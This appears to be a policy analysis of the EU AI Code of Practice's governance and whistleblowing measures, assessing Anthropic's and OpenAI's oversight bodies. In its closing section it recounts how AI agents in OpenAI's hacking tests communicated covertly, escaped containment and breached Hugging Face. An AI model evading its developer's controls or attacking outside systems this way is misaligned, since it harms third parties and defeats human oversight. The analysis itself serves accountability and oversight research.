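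Measure 8.2 might not have helped the team, because it covers only people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1, and researchers working on the control of future systems may have none. If they did, the board would have to oversee their share of resources. To do that, it would need a definition of the total, monthly figures for actual use, and a list of refused requests showing who refused each one. With those records, the directors could have checked Leike's complaint quickly.

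A fixed percentage is still a crude way to judge whether resources are adequate. Twenty per cent could be wasteful in a quiet quarter and too little just before a launch. The advantage of a fixed percentage is that outsiders can check it if the company publishes both the total and the amount used, but OpenAI published neither.

### The seven indicators of a healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3 requires Signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate measures to ensure that the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1 "take a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". The word "balanced" applies to too much caution as well as too little, so a company could also use it against a risk officer who objects to every launch.

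Culture probably matters here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that culture, leadership structure and incentives affect risk management "in various ways", which is true but gives a company little help in deciding what to do. The Code is more specific, giving seven examples of indicators. The first three resemble those that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, drew up for banks.

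The list starts with the tone that leaders set, for example by clearly communicating the Framework to staff. Briefings and attendance are easy to count. Written statements are even easier to collect, but they are weak evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 50% for leadership commitment for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security", while Meta and Google DeepMind got 10% for vaguer language. Better evidence is what leaders do when following the Framework means giving something up, such as whether they have ever postponed a launch because of it and what they told staff about the reason.

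The next indicator is whether people can challenge decisions about systemic risk. Meeting minutes can show who objected, whether the objection reached the directors, and whether anything changed as a result. If twelve launches in a row have no recorded objection, the decisions may have been easy or staff may have given up objecting. Someone independent would have to interview the people who attended the meetings to find out which.

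Incentives and independence come third. Contracts and bonus rules show whether evaluators earn more when a model ships on time, and promotion records show whether cautious evaluators advance. Shares are harder to deal with, because an evaluator who holds €2 million in company shares gains €100,000 if a launch raises the company's value by 5%, even if their bonus doesn't depend on the launch. A company could partly offset this by letting evaluators sell early or by paying them more in cash, but the incentive remains while they hold shares.

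Fourth, anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so, and understand the Framework. This one includes its own method of measurement, which nuclear operators have used for decades. However, a company-wide average can hide a problem within one team. At Tern, 94% of the 150 staff might be comfortable raising concerns, while the nine who are not make up the entire evaluation team. Tern would have to break the results down by team to notice this, and in a team of nine that could reveal who gave which answers. An outside firm could hold the individual answers and give the directors only its conclusions.

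The fifth indicator is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and that the company acts on reports appropriately. Gannet could track the number of reports, how long managers take to reply, and how many reports lead to a change. Four reports a year from 2,000 people might mean that staff have little to report or that they are afraid to report, so the count is easier to interpret alongside the survey. The count is also a poor target, because a manager who needs more reports can ask staff to file trivial ones.

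The sixth is informing workers every year about the whistleblower policy and making it easy to find. It is by far the easiest to verify, because a dated email and a web page are enough. But it is weak evidence about culture, since a company can send the email every year and still punish anyone who relies on the policy.

The last indicator is not retaliating against people who disclose information about systemic risks. A reviewer could compare the ratings, pay and departures of people who reported something with those of similar colleagues over the following two years, and look for legal threats. There will usually be very few cases, and a bad rating can have an innocent explanation. There is even less public evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), which cites Measure 8.3, notes that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement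 clauses in severance agreements in July 2024 and that no retaliation incidents there had become public since the institute's previous assessment that summer. The renunciation changes what former staff can say, but the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence because successful retaliation may also keep people quiet.

A company has some reason to measure these things even though the list only gives examples. The glossary includes the governance measures in Commitment 8 among "systemic risk mitigations", and in recital (a) Signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work. A Signatory that promotes a healthy culture but never checks whether it has one is not following that principle.

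Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, according to Martino Lena. Officials who spent months there would learn things about the culture that aren't written down, although staff might be more guarded around them.

### Whether non-retaliation is a duty

Measure 8.3 treats non-retaliation as evidence of a healthy risk culture rather than as a duty the company has committed to. The lists in Measures 8.1 and 8.2 are minimums, but Measure 8.3 gives only "examples of indicators" and joins the last two with "and/or", so a company can rely on some and not others.

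Retaliation can be evidence that a Signatory has breached its duty to promote a healthy risk culture, even though the indicator on non-retaliation is not a separate duty. Recital (i) requires Signatories to read the risk culture duty with its purpose in mind, and a company that fires people for talking to the regulator is doing roughly the opposite of promoting a healthy risk culture.

The difference would matter if Gannet dismissed an evaluator for sending test results to the AI Office. Under a duty not to retaliate, the AI Office would only need to show that Gannet dismissed the evaluator for that reason. As the text stands, the AI Office also has to show that Gannet is failing to promote a healthy culture overall. Gannet could respond with good survey results, a busy reporting channel and its annual email about the whistleblower policy. One dismissal might not outweigh this evidence, though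 three in a year probably would.

### Whom and what the indicator covers

The indicator covers "any person" with information from work-related activities performed for the company, including contractors, former staff and outside testers the company hired. It does not cover an independent researcher who finds a flaw without working for the company, or a colleague who only encouraged someone else to report.

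The wording on disclosures is ambiguous. It refers to a person "publishing or providing information", describes where the information came from, and then adds "to competent authorities". The indicator covers both publication and reports to authorities if that last phrase applies only to "providing", but only reports to authorities if it applies to both verbs.

The broader reading is better, because people do not normally publish something *to* an authority, and "publishing" would add almost nothing on the narrow reading. The third draft gives the narrow reading some support, since it covered only disclosures to authorities, and companies would prefer that reading because publication can expose trade secrets. An employee who posts test results online therefore might not be protected.

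On either reading, the indicator doesn't cover people who raise a concern only inside the company, such as Gannet's risk officer or the engineer at Tern. The indicators on challenge and internal reporting help them to some extent, but neither covers retaliation. The gap is strange because raising a concern internally before a launch is usually the quickest way to prevent harm.

The information must concern systemic risks from the company's models, and the person must have "reasonable grounds to believe its veracity". The information does not have to be true, and the person's motives do not matter. The indicator still covers an evaluator who sends the AI Office a test log that looks genuine but later turns out to be mislabelled. It would not cover someone who passed on a rumour without checking it. The person also does not have to believe that the company has broken the law, which helps when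 no specific rule covers a new danger.

The broad definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, negative evaluations, a hostile work environment and legal action, so a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement could count.

### How a commitment became an example

Non-retaliation had a stronger position in the earlier drafts, although the final wording covers more people.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
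|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Part of a separate commitment on whistleblowing, with six possible KPIs | Separate commitment, no KPIs | Last of seven example indicators |
| People | Those whom the EU whistleblower directive covers | Any worker | Any person with information from work for the company |
| Disclosures | Internal and external reports under the directive | Information to the AI Office or national authorities | Information to competent authorities and, probably, publication |
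| Belief | As in the directive | None stated in the commitment | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* largely restated existing law for companies with more than 50 employees, including deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. The draft explained that various stakeholders had wanted the most important obligations repeated in the Code. Its suggested KPIs would have had companies document the number and type of reports they received and how quickly they responded. Judging the fifth indicator today would require much the same information.

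The third draft reduced this to a single sentence, in which companies promised not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks and to tell staff each year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, objected that the draft had "seemingly stripped back" the whistleblower protections. That draft still had a separate commitment on non-retaliation, so her objection applies more strongly to the final text. When the final text appeared, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped to lead its work on the AI Act, told IAPP that providers had "obtained important concessions". His description fits the change to non-retaliation, though he may not have been referring to it.

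The chairs did not explain this change. Their statement on the final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mentions difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". It also lists whistleblower protection among the legal gaps that the AI Act leaves and other measures would need to fill. The chairs recommended a dedicated AI Office channel that would allow anonymous communication and give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels, including response deadlines, options for public disclosure and clear rules on trade secrets.

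The legal constraints may partly explain the downgrade. The Code exists to help companies show compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, while whistleblower protection comes from Article 87 and the directive. That is a good reason not to restate the directive in the Code, but a poor reason to downgrade a promise not to retaliate, because the drafters kept the promise's content, widened it, and placed it under a measure based on Article 55. If non-retaliation is relevant enough to risk management to be an indicator, it could also have been a commitment. Resistance from the companies is a plausible alternative explanation, but the chairs' statement neither confirms nor excludes it.

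A commitment would in any case have bound only the companies that signed. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, on the ground that codes "have limited legal effect". Employees, whether or not they work for a Signatory, have to rely on the directive and the national laws that implement it for rights they can enforce in court.

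## Anthropic's governance bodies tested against the Code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does well on oversight because it has a board risk committee, a trust of outsiders that can elect most of the directors, and an officer in charge of its policy on catastrophic risk. It does less well on monitoring because that officer, its closest equivalent to Gannet's chief risk officer, also approves launches. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to its chief science officer.

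The main public document is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy in force since 8 July 2026. Anthropic has to give the AI Office a separate Framework, and has described the EU's Frameworks as building on the policy. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law on frontier AI. The unpublished EU document could name people whom the policy leaves out, so a gap in the policy justifies questions but does not prove a breach of the Code.

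| Responsibility in Measure 8.1 | Closest match in Anthropic's public arrangements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board's safety and risk committee, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Filled |
| Ownership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Filled |
| Support and monitoring | The Responsible Scaling Officer, if the post is not ownership | Missing, or held by someone with a conflict of interest |
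| Assurance | A yearly outside check of procedures, outside reviews of some risk reports, and an internal review | Doubtful |

### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board has seven seats. In October 2026, shortly before the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held one and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chaired the board. Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital held another. The Trust elects the other four directors and had filled three of those seats, with Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The Code's presumption on oversight describes a committee of this kind, but the scaling policy gives Anthropic's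 committee no role in a launch.

The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it holds a special class of shares whose only real power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' interests against its mission and the people it affects, which gives directors some legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit.

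Four of seven seats is a thin majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant and that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. If the three directors elected by the Trust had wanted to stop a launch that October and the other three had wanted to go ahead, Amodei would have had the casting vote.

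One of the four seats is also less secure than the rest. When the Trust picks a "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on that committee. She can do so because Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from its usual expectation that such committees be independent, and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of its board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Under the reported rules, they can do so only for this one seat, but losing it would be enough to end the Trust's majority.

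The trustees have good financial independence, but their independence in other respects is harder to judge. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check who could change or dissolve the Trust. In October the trustees were Neil Shah, from global health; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One place was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks this is a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters more for judging a disputed test result than for choosing directors, because trustees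 without technical staff would have to depend on an account of the result from the executives or an outside reviewer.

### Who decides on a release

Frazier also told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The scaling policy is clearer and gives that decision to two executives.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and on some that it uses only internally. Its own experts assess the risks and write the draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders then criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They promptly send the approved report to the board and the Trust, with their decisions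 and the internal criticism. It is valuable that the directors and trustees see this criticism, but they see it only after the executives have decided.

There is one exception. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose. If this argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), taken from the Wall Street Journal, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, and in this case it clearly can. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. In practice, the same two executives will probably decide, and they keep the final say if the answer is no.

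Many launches will also fall between two Risk Reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis of the new model at release. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions, but the policy's steps for informing the board and the Trust apply to Risk Reports and are not expressly extended to these separate analyses. The Trust gets regular briefings on evaluations and safeguards, so it would probably hear of a major launch in advance, but it has no written right to advance notice.

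Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much can depend on the people who decide. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, which its policy then set at fully replacing an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Under the rules at the time, the company's experts prepared the assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the determination. The two had to inform the board and the Trust of a decision to deploy before going ahead. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced those rules two weeks after the sabotage report and dropped that sequence.

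### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The current policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". According to AI Productivity, co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan took over the post in October 2024 from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish, who remained chief technology officer. No successor appears in Anthropic's log of policy updates between then and May 2026.

If the post is the monitoring role, Kaplan's appointment very probably fails the Code's presumption, for the same reason that Gannet's head of research could not be its chief risk officer. A chief science officer could advise researchers without being responsible for their work, but Anthropic would have to show that this is the case. McCandlish, as chief technology officer, would have had the same difficulty. Anthropic has chosen two senior technical founders in a row, which suggests that it wants someone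 who understands the models and has authority over the people who build them. The Code asks for someone further removed from the development work.

The officer's duties fit ownership much better. They include approving decisions to develop or deploy models, reviewing major contracts, ensuring the work has enough resources, and interpreting the policy where it is unclear. These are largely the tasks of someone who manages a risk. On this reading, Kaplan can also hold a senior research job, since under the Code risk owners are meant to run the activities that create the risk. Anthropic also avoids making a safety chief accountable for launches without the power to stop them.

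That leaves nobody in the policy to do the monitoring. The chief executive cannot do it, just as Gannet's could not. The policy lets staff report possible breaches to at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This executive comes closest to being an independent monitor, but receiving complaints is a much smaller job than checking every assessment. In 2024 Anthropic was hiring a head of responsible scaling, who could do the checking if that person were an executive independent of research. It also planned an Executive Risk Council, but for security programmes, and it called those plans non-binding. The simplest fix would be to give the monitoring to an executive such as the finance chief or the general counsel, with a few technical staff, and leave Kaplan's powers as they are.

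Anthropic's arrangement has an advantage over the Code's because Anthropic's officer has to approve a launch. A co-founder is also harder to push aside than an employee. Someone in Kaplan's position could refuse to sign and expect the chief executive to take the refusal seriously.

The policy has no rule for disagreements between the two executives or for who may appoint or dismiss the officer. Amodei could replace a reluctant officer the day before a launch without clearly breaking it. Kaplan, the current officer, is also a founder, which weakens his independence from the board. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, so he has a say in electing three of the directors who are supposed to oversee him. The policy does address one conflict of interest by requiring that at least one board member receive any staff report about the officer's own conduct.

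### Internal and outside review

For assurance, Anthropic regularly reviews how it carries out the policy and, roughly once a year, pays an outside firm to check whether it followed the main procedures. The firm doesn't assess whether those procedures led to good decisions, so it could confirm that the two required people signed every Risk Report without examining whether they should have.

The internal review has found faults. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late, that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin its policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. It had decent reasons, since rushed tests are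 worse and nobody could measure the margin reliably. Still, the company itself found the breaches, judged how serious they were and rewrote the rules, and an independent auditor's report to the directors would have been a useful check on all three steps.

Outside reviews of the Risk Reports come closer to what the Code means by assurance. The reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and publish their view of its reasoning and conclusions, and of the redactions. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Trust can also request one at any time. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and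 have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the launch.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part is the research threshold, external review is now compulsory when Anthropic heavily redacts a Risk Report on a model that crosses it.

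The policy does not put anyone in charge of assurance. It does not mention a head of internal audit or require the yearly outside check to go to the board or the Trust. Anthropic could assign assurance to a sub-committee of the board without hiring anyone, which would bring the company much closer to the Code's presumption.

### Stronger or weaker since 2023

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, had the board approve evaluations in advance. Version 2.0 dropped this step a year later because the best tests changed too often, but it gave the Responsible Scaling Officer more duties and added internal criticism and outside expert advice.

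The largest change came with version 3.0, in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped what it had presented as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That commitment had implied that it would pause if it had to. Its main reason for the change was that a pause by one company could leave the most careless developers setting the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report another reason: the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its promises, and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar ones.

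Later versions of the policy mostly strengthened the Trust's oversight. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to ask for outside reviews, approve the reviewers and expect regular briefings. But the July version requires Anthropic to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with only some employees (at least 200), where previously all staff with regular clearance received them. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change leaves fewer people able to notice when the public version omits something important, though the policy relies on staff to object when that happens.

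Overall, the Trust has better information and one new veto, while the two executives have more freedom over ordinary launches. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later accepted it because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also warned that Anthropic was still largely "grading its own homework". Other critics are harsher. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) backed a statement accusing the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. A better executive in the monitoring role would not resolve that complaint, because it concerns the company's strategy.

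Anthropic's argument about competitors is a fairly good reason not to promise a pause, but a poor reason to leave the decision to two executives, because directors can weigh what competitors are doing just as well. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it requires the board and the Trust to approve a decision that leans heavily on that argument. Williams and Freund suggested going further by requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability level, which they thought would add relatively little burden. Part-time directors could not examine every minor release, but a capability level would spare them most of those. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back", and for most launches Anthropic's policy relies on the two executives being willing.

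## OpenAI's governance bodies tested against the Code

OpenAI has a board committee that can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's policy gives its directors no such power over most launches. But in its public summary for the EU, OpenAI assigns oversight of systemic risk to the board of its Irish subsidiary rather than to this committee, and does not assign assurance to anyone. The power to halt a release was also of little use in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

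### The Foundation and the company

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), but a special class of shares gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them.

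OpenAI confirmed these rights in undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and had to decide whether to object to the restructuring. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) sets out the Delaware terms, and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a longer memorandum with OpenAI. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore the shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance the two. The undertakings do not settle who decides whether something is a safety issue, so a director could treat a launch date as a purely commercial question.

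Neither side can end the California memorandum alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no fixed period for that notice.

Critics doubt that the Foundation would ever use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit's board did dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. This partly supports Weissman, since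 it suggests that a board's legal powers are much less effective if the staff will not accept their use. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, was slightly more positive, picking out two "silver linings" in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*: the rule that directors consider only the mission, and the powers of the safety committee.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

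OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee in September 2024. The Decoder listed four members: Zico Kolter, the chair and a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. At that time, the committee and the full board shared the power to delay a release. Under the 2025 undertakings, the committee itself can require safeguards, up to halting a release. OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

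It is hard to tell whether the committee has ever used this power. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter would not say whether it had halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He did say that its concerns range well beyond existential risk.

The committee's independence from the company is also only partial. Its chair, Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend the board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The other members may sit on it. The undertakings gave OpenAI a year to have one more director who serves only on the Foundation's board, which implies that Kolter was the only one in October 2025. The other three committee members were therefore also directors of the company. If the company's board approved a launch, these three would have taken part in the decision and would also make up most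 of the committee that could reverse it.

The Code does not forbid this overlap, since members of a board committee are normally directors of the company. The overlap is a bigger problem for OpenAI's broader claim that a separate nonprofit keeps the business in check. Its one advantage is that directors who sit on both boards know what the business is planning.

The committee's ability to check what managers tell it may matter more. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and employees free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this right to have its own people repeat a test. Anthropic's published policy gives its trustees no equivalent right.

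### A second overseer in Ireland

The relevant company under the Code is the provider, which for OpenAI's models in the EU is OpenAI Ireland Limited. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework. It states that this subsidiary's board exercises systemic risk oversight "for EU purposes".

The choice fits the wording of Measure 8.1, since the Irish directors are the provider's own management body, but it fits the measure's purpose less well. A parent company can usually replace its subsidiary's directors, and OpenAI's research leadership is in California. The Irish board could presumably refuse to offer a model in the EU, but it is hard to see how it could stop a dangerous test in San Francisco. OpenAI's summary does not name the Irish directors or explain how they work with the Safety and Security Committee, except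 that both receive material updates to the framework. OpenAI could fix the mismatch quite easily by also naming the committee as an overseer, which would give the formal duty to a body with the power to act on it.

### Owners, monitors and auditors

The other three responsibilities are harder to match. The full Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may fill some of these gaps.

| Responsibility in Measure 8.1 | Closest match in OpenAI's public arrangements | Result |
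|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Filled, but the body with the duty has less power |
| Ownership | OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decisions on releases | Filled for releases, unclear for tests and incidents |
| Support and monitoring | The Safety Advisory Group, or the chief compliance officer | Doubtful |
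| Assurance | Nobody, although the company has an audit and risk committee | Missing |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its voluntary policy on severe risks, comes closest to describing risk ownership. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different teams recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, can approve or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. This makes responsibility for releases clear. But the Code's presumption calls for particular risks to be assigned to the executives who run research and product, and OpenAI's public documents do not do this.

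The Safety Advisory Group does much of what a monitor should do, because it assesses both the models and their safeguards, but it is advisory, and the Code's presumption calls for an executive. Under the first version of the framework, in 2023, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. If that is still the case, the chief executive both chooses the group's members and can reject their advice. The chief compliance officer would be a more independent monitor. OpenAI mentions ongoing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk managers follow the framework, but this is a narrower task than assessing how dangerous a model is.

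At least three people have led OpenAI's Preparedness team since 2023, which makes for an unstable post, though its holder might seem a natural choice for one of these roles. The latest, Dylan Scandinaro, took over in February 2026 and has since moved to other work, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the team still existed and that the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain. CTech reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had also left.

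The two accounts may differ mostly over what counts as disbanding a team. The work could continue under Jain without a separate head of preparedness. But OpenAI's May 2026 summary lists the head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, and three months later an outsider could not easily tell who held that post. After the dispute over the Superalignment team's computing power, OpenAI had good reason to be clearer.

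The clearest gap is in assurance. OpenAI pays outside auditors to examine its information security, but these audits cover how well it protects data and models, not how well it judges a model's danger. OpenAI assesses its EU framework every year, but its lawyers decide what factors to consider, and the public summary describes no step in which an auditor reports to the directors. The California undertakings require an audit and risk committee made up entirely of independent directors. That committee could provide this assurance, but the undertakings do not extend its remit to systemic risk.

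### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident began during tests of hacking ability, in which OpenAI ran many agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the activity came from the internal prototype, but some came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. OpenAI described what its staff knew in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

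| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or acted |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff trace it to agents in a hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5–7 July | An outage reveals that agents have taken over an internal service | Security staff repair it, and the tests resume |
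| 8–13 July | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI stops the test, informs Hugging Face and tells the public |

Outside investigators counted about 700 agents in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and private code from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

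The damage was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm in its EU framework, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. But the framework's description of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, as happened here. The case therefore tests whether OpenAI could manage one of the Code's four systemic risks while the consequences were still fairly small.

### Who was in charge

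The Code gives the response to serious incidents to the risk owners. OpenAI's public record does not show who they were.

On 27 June, on-call staff decided to let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledges in the technical report that they had already worked out that agents were using an internal service to communicate and to move through the network. Yet when the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about this communication or did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the decision to let the test continue. The failure to pass the information up to people with the authority to use it seems at least as serious, because an on-call engineer can easily misjudge one alert, and escalation exists to catch such mistakes.

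After 20 July the response was much more orderly. Teams from across the company reported regularly to executive leadership, and OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was briefing the Safety and Security Committee regularly on new controls, but did not name an executive in charge of the response. When journalists questioned Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, on 23 July, he said the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026).

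The best evidence that decision-making authority was unclear is OpenAI's own list of remedies. OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing a test, isolating systems, notifying those affected and approving a restart, and plans to specify which teams must take part in a response. Somebody may have held these powers on paper before July, but OpenAI would hardly need to clarify them if it had been clear and well known who that was.

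OpenAI also had separate incident plans for AI safety and cybersecurity, and it admits that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into either category. Staff could treat the outage of 5 July as a security fault and repair it competently without ever asking why the models had behaved that way. A risk owner for loss of control would have had a reason to investigate the models' behaviour.

The Safety and Security Committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could probably have demanded stronger safeguards for the tests, but only if someone had told it. OpenAI's accounts mention the committee's involvement only after the discovery. The staff who noticed the activity in May seem to have had no way to reach someone who would act. There is no sign that they feared punishment, a concern that OpenAI's exit agreements had raised until 2024.

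### Whether OpenAI could have prevented it

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It has to switch off some safeguards in these tests, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. It had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. It describes the case as a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. A hacking test also produces alerts that look like hacking, so the on-call staff's decision in June was harder than it now appears.

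OpenAI's critics reply that it had several chances to stop the agents and discovered the breach only after a week, when Hugging Face had already disclosed it. Forlini calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and points out that its technical report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and is less technical than Hugging Face's. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

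The critics have the better argument on prevention, largely because of what OpenAI itself disclosed. The company already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most agents that its staff used for coding, but it did not monitor these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Unknown flaws explain how the agents got out, but not why the most dangerous tests had less monitoring than routine coding. That is a question for a risk owner, whether or not anyone decided where to use the monitors.

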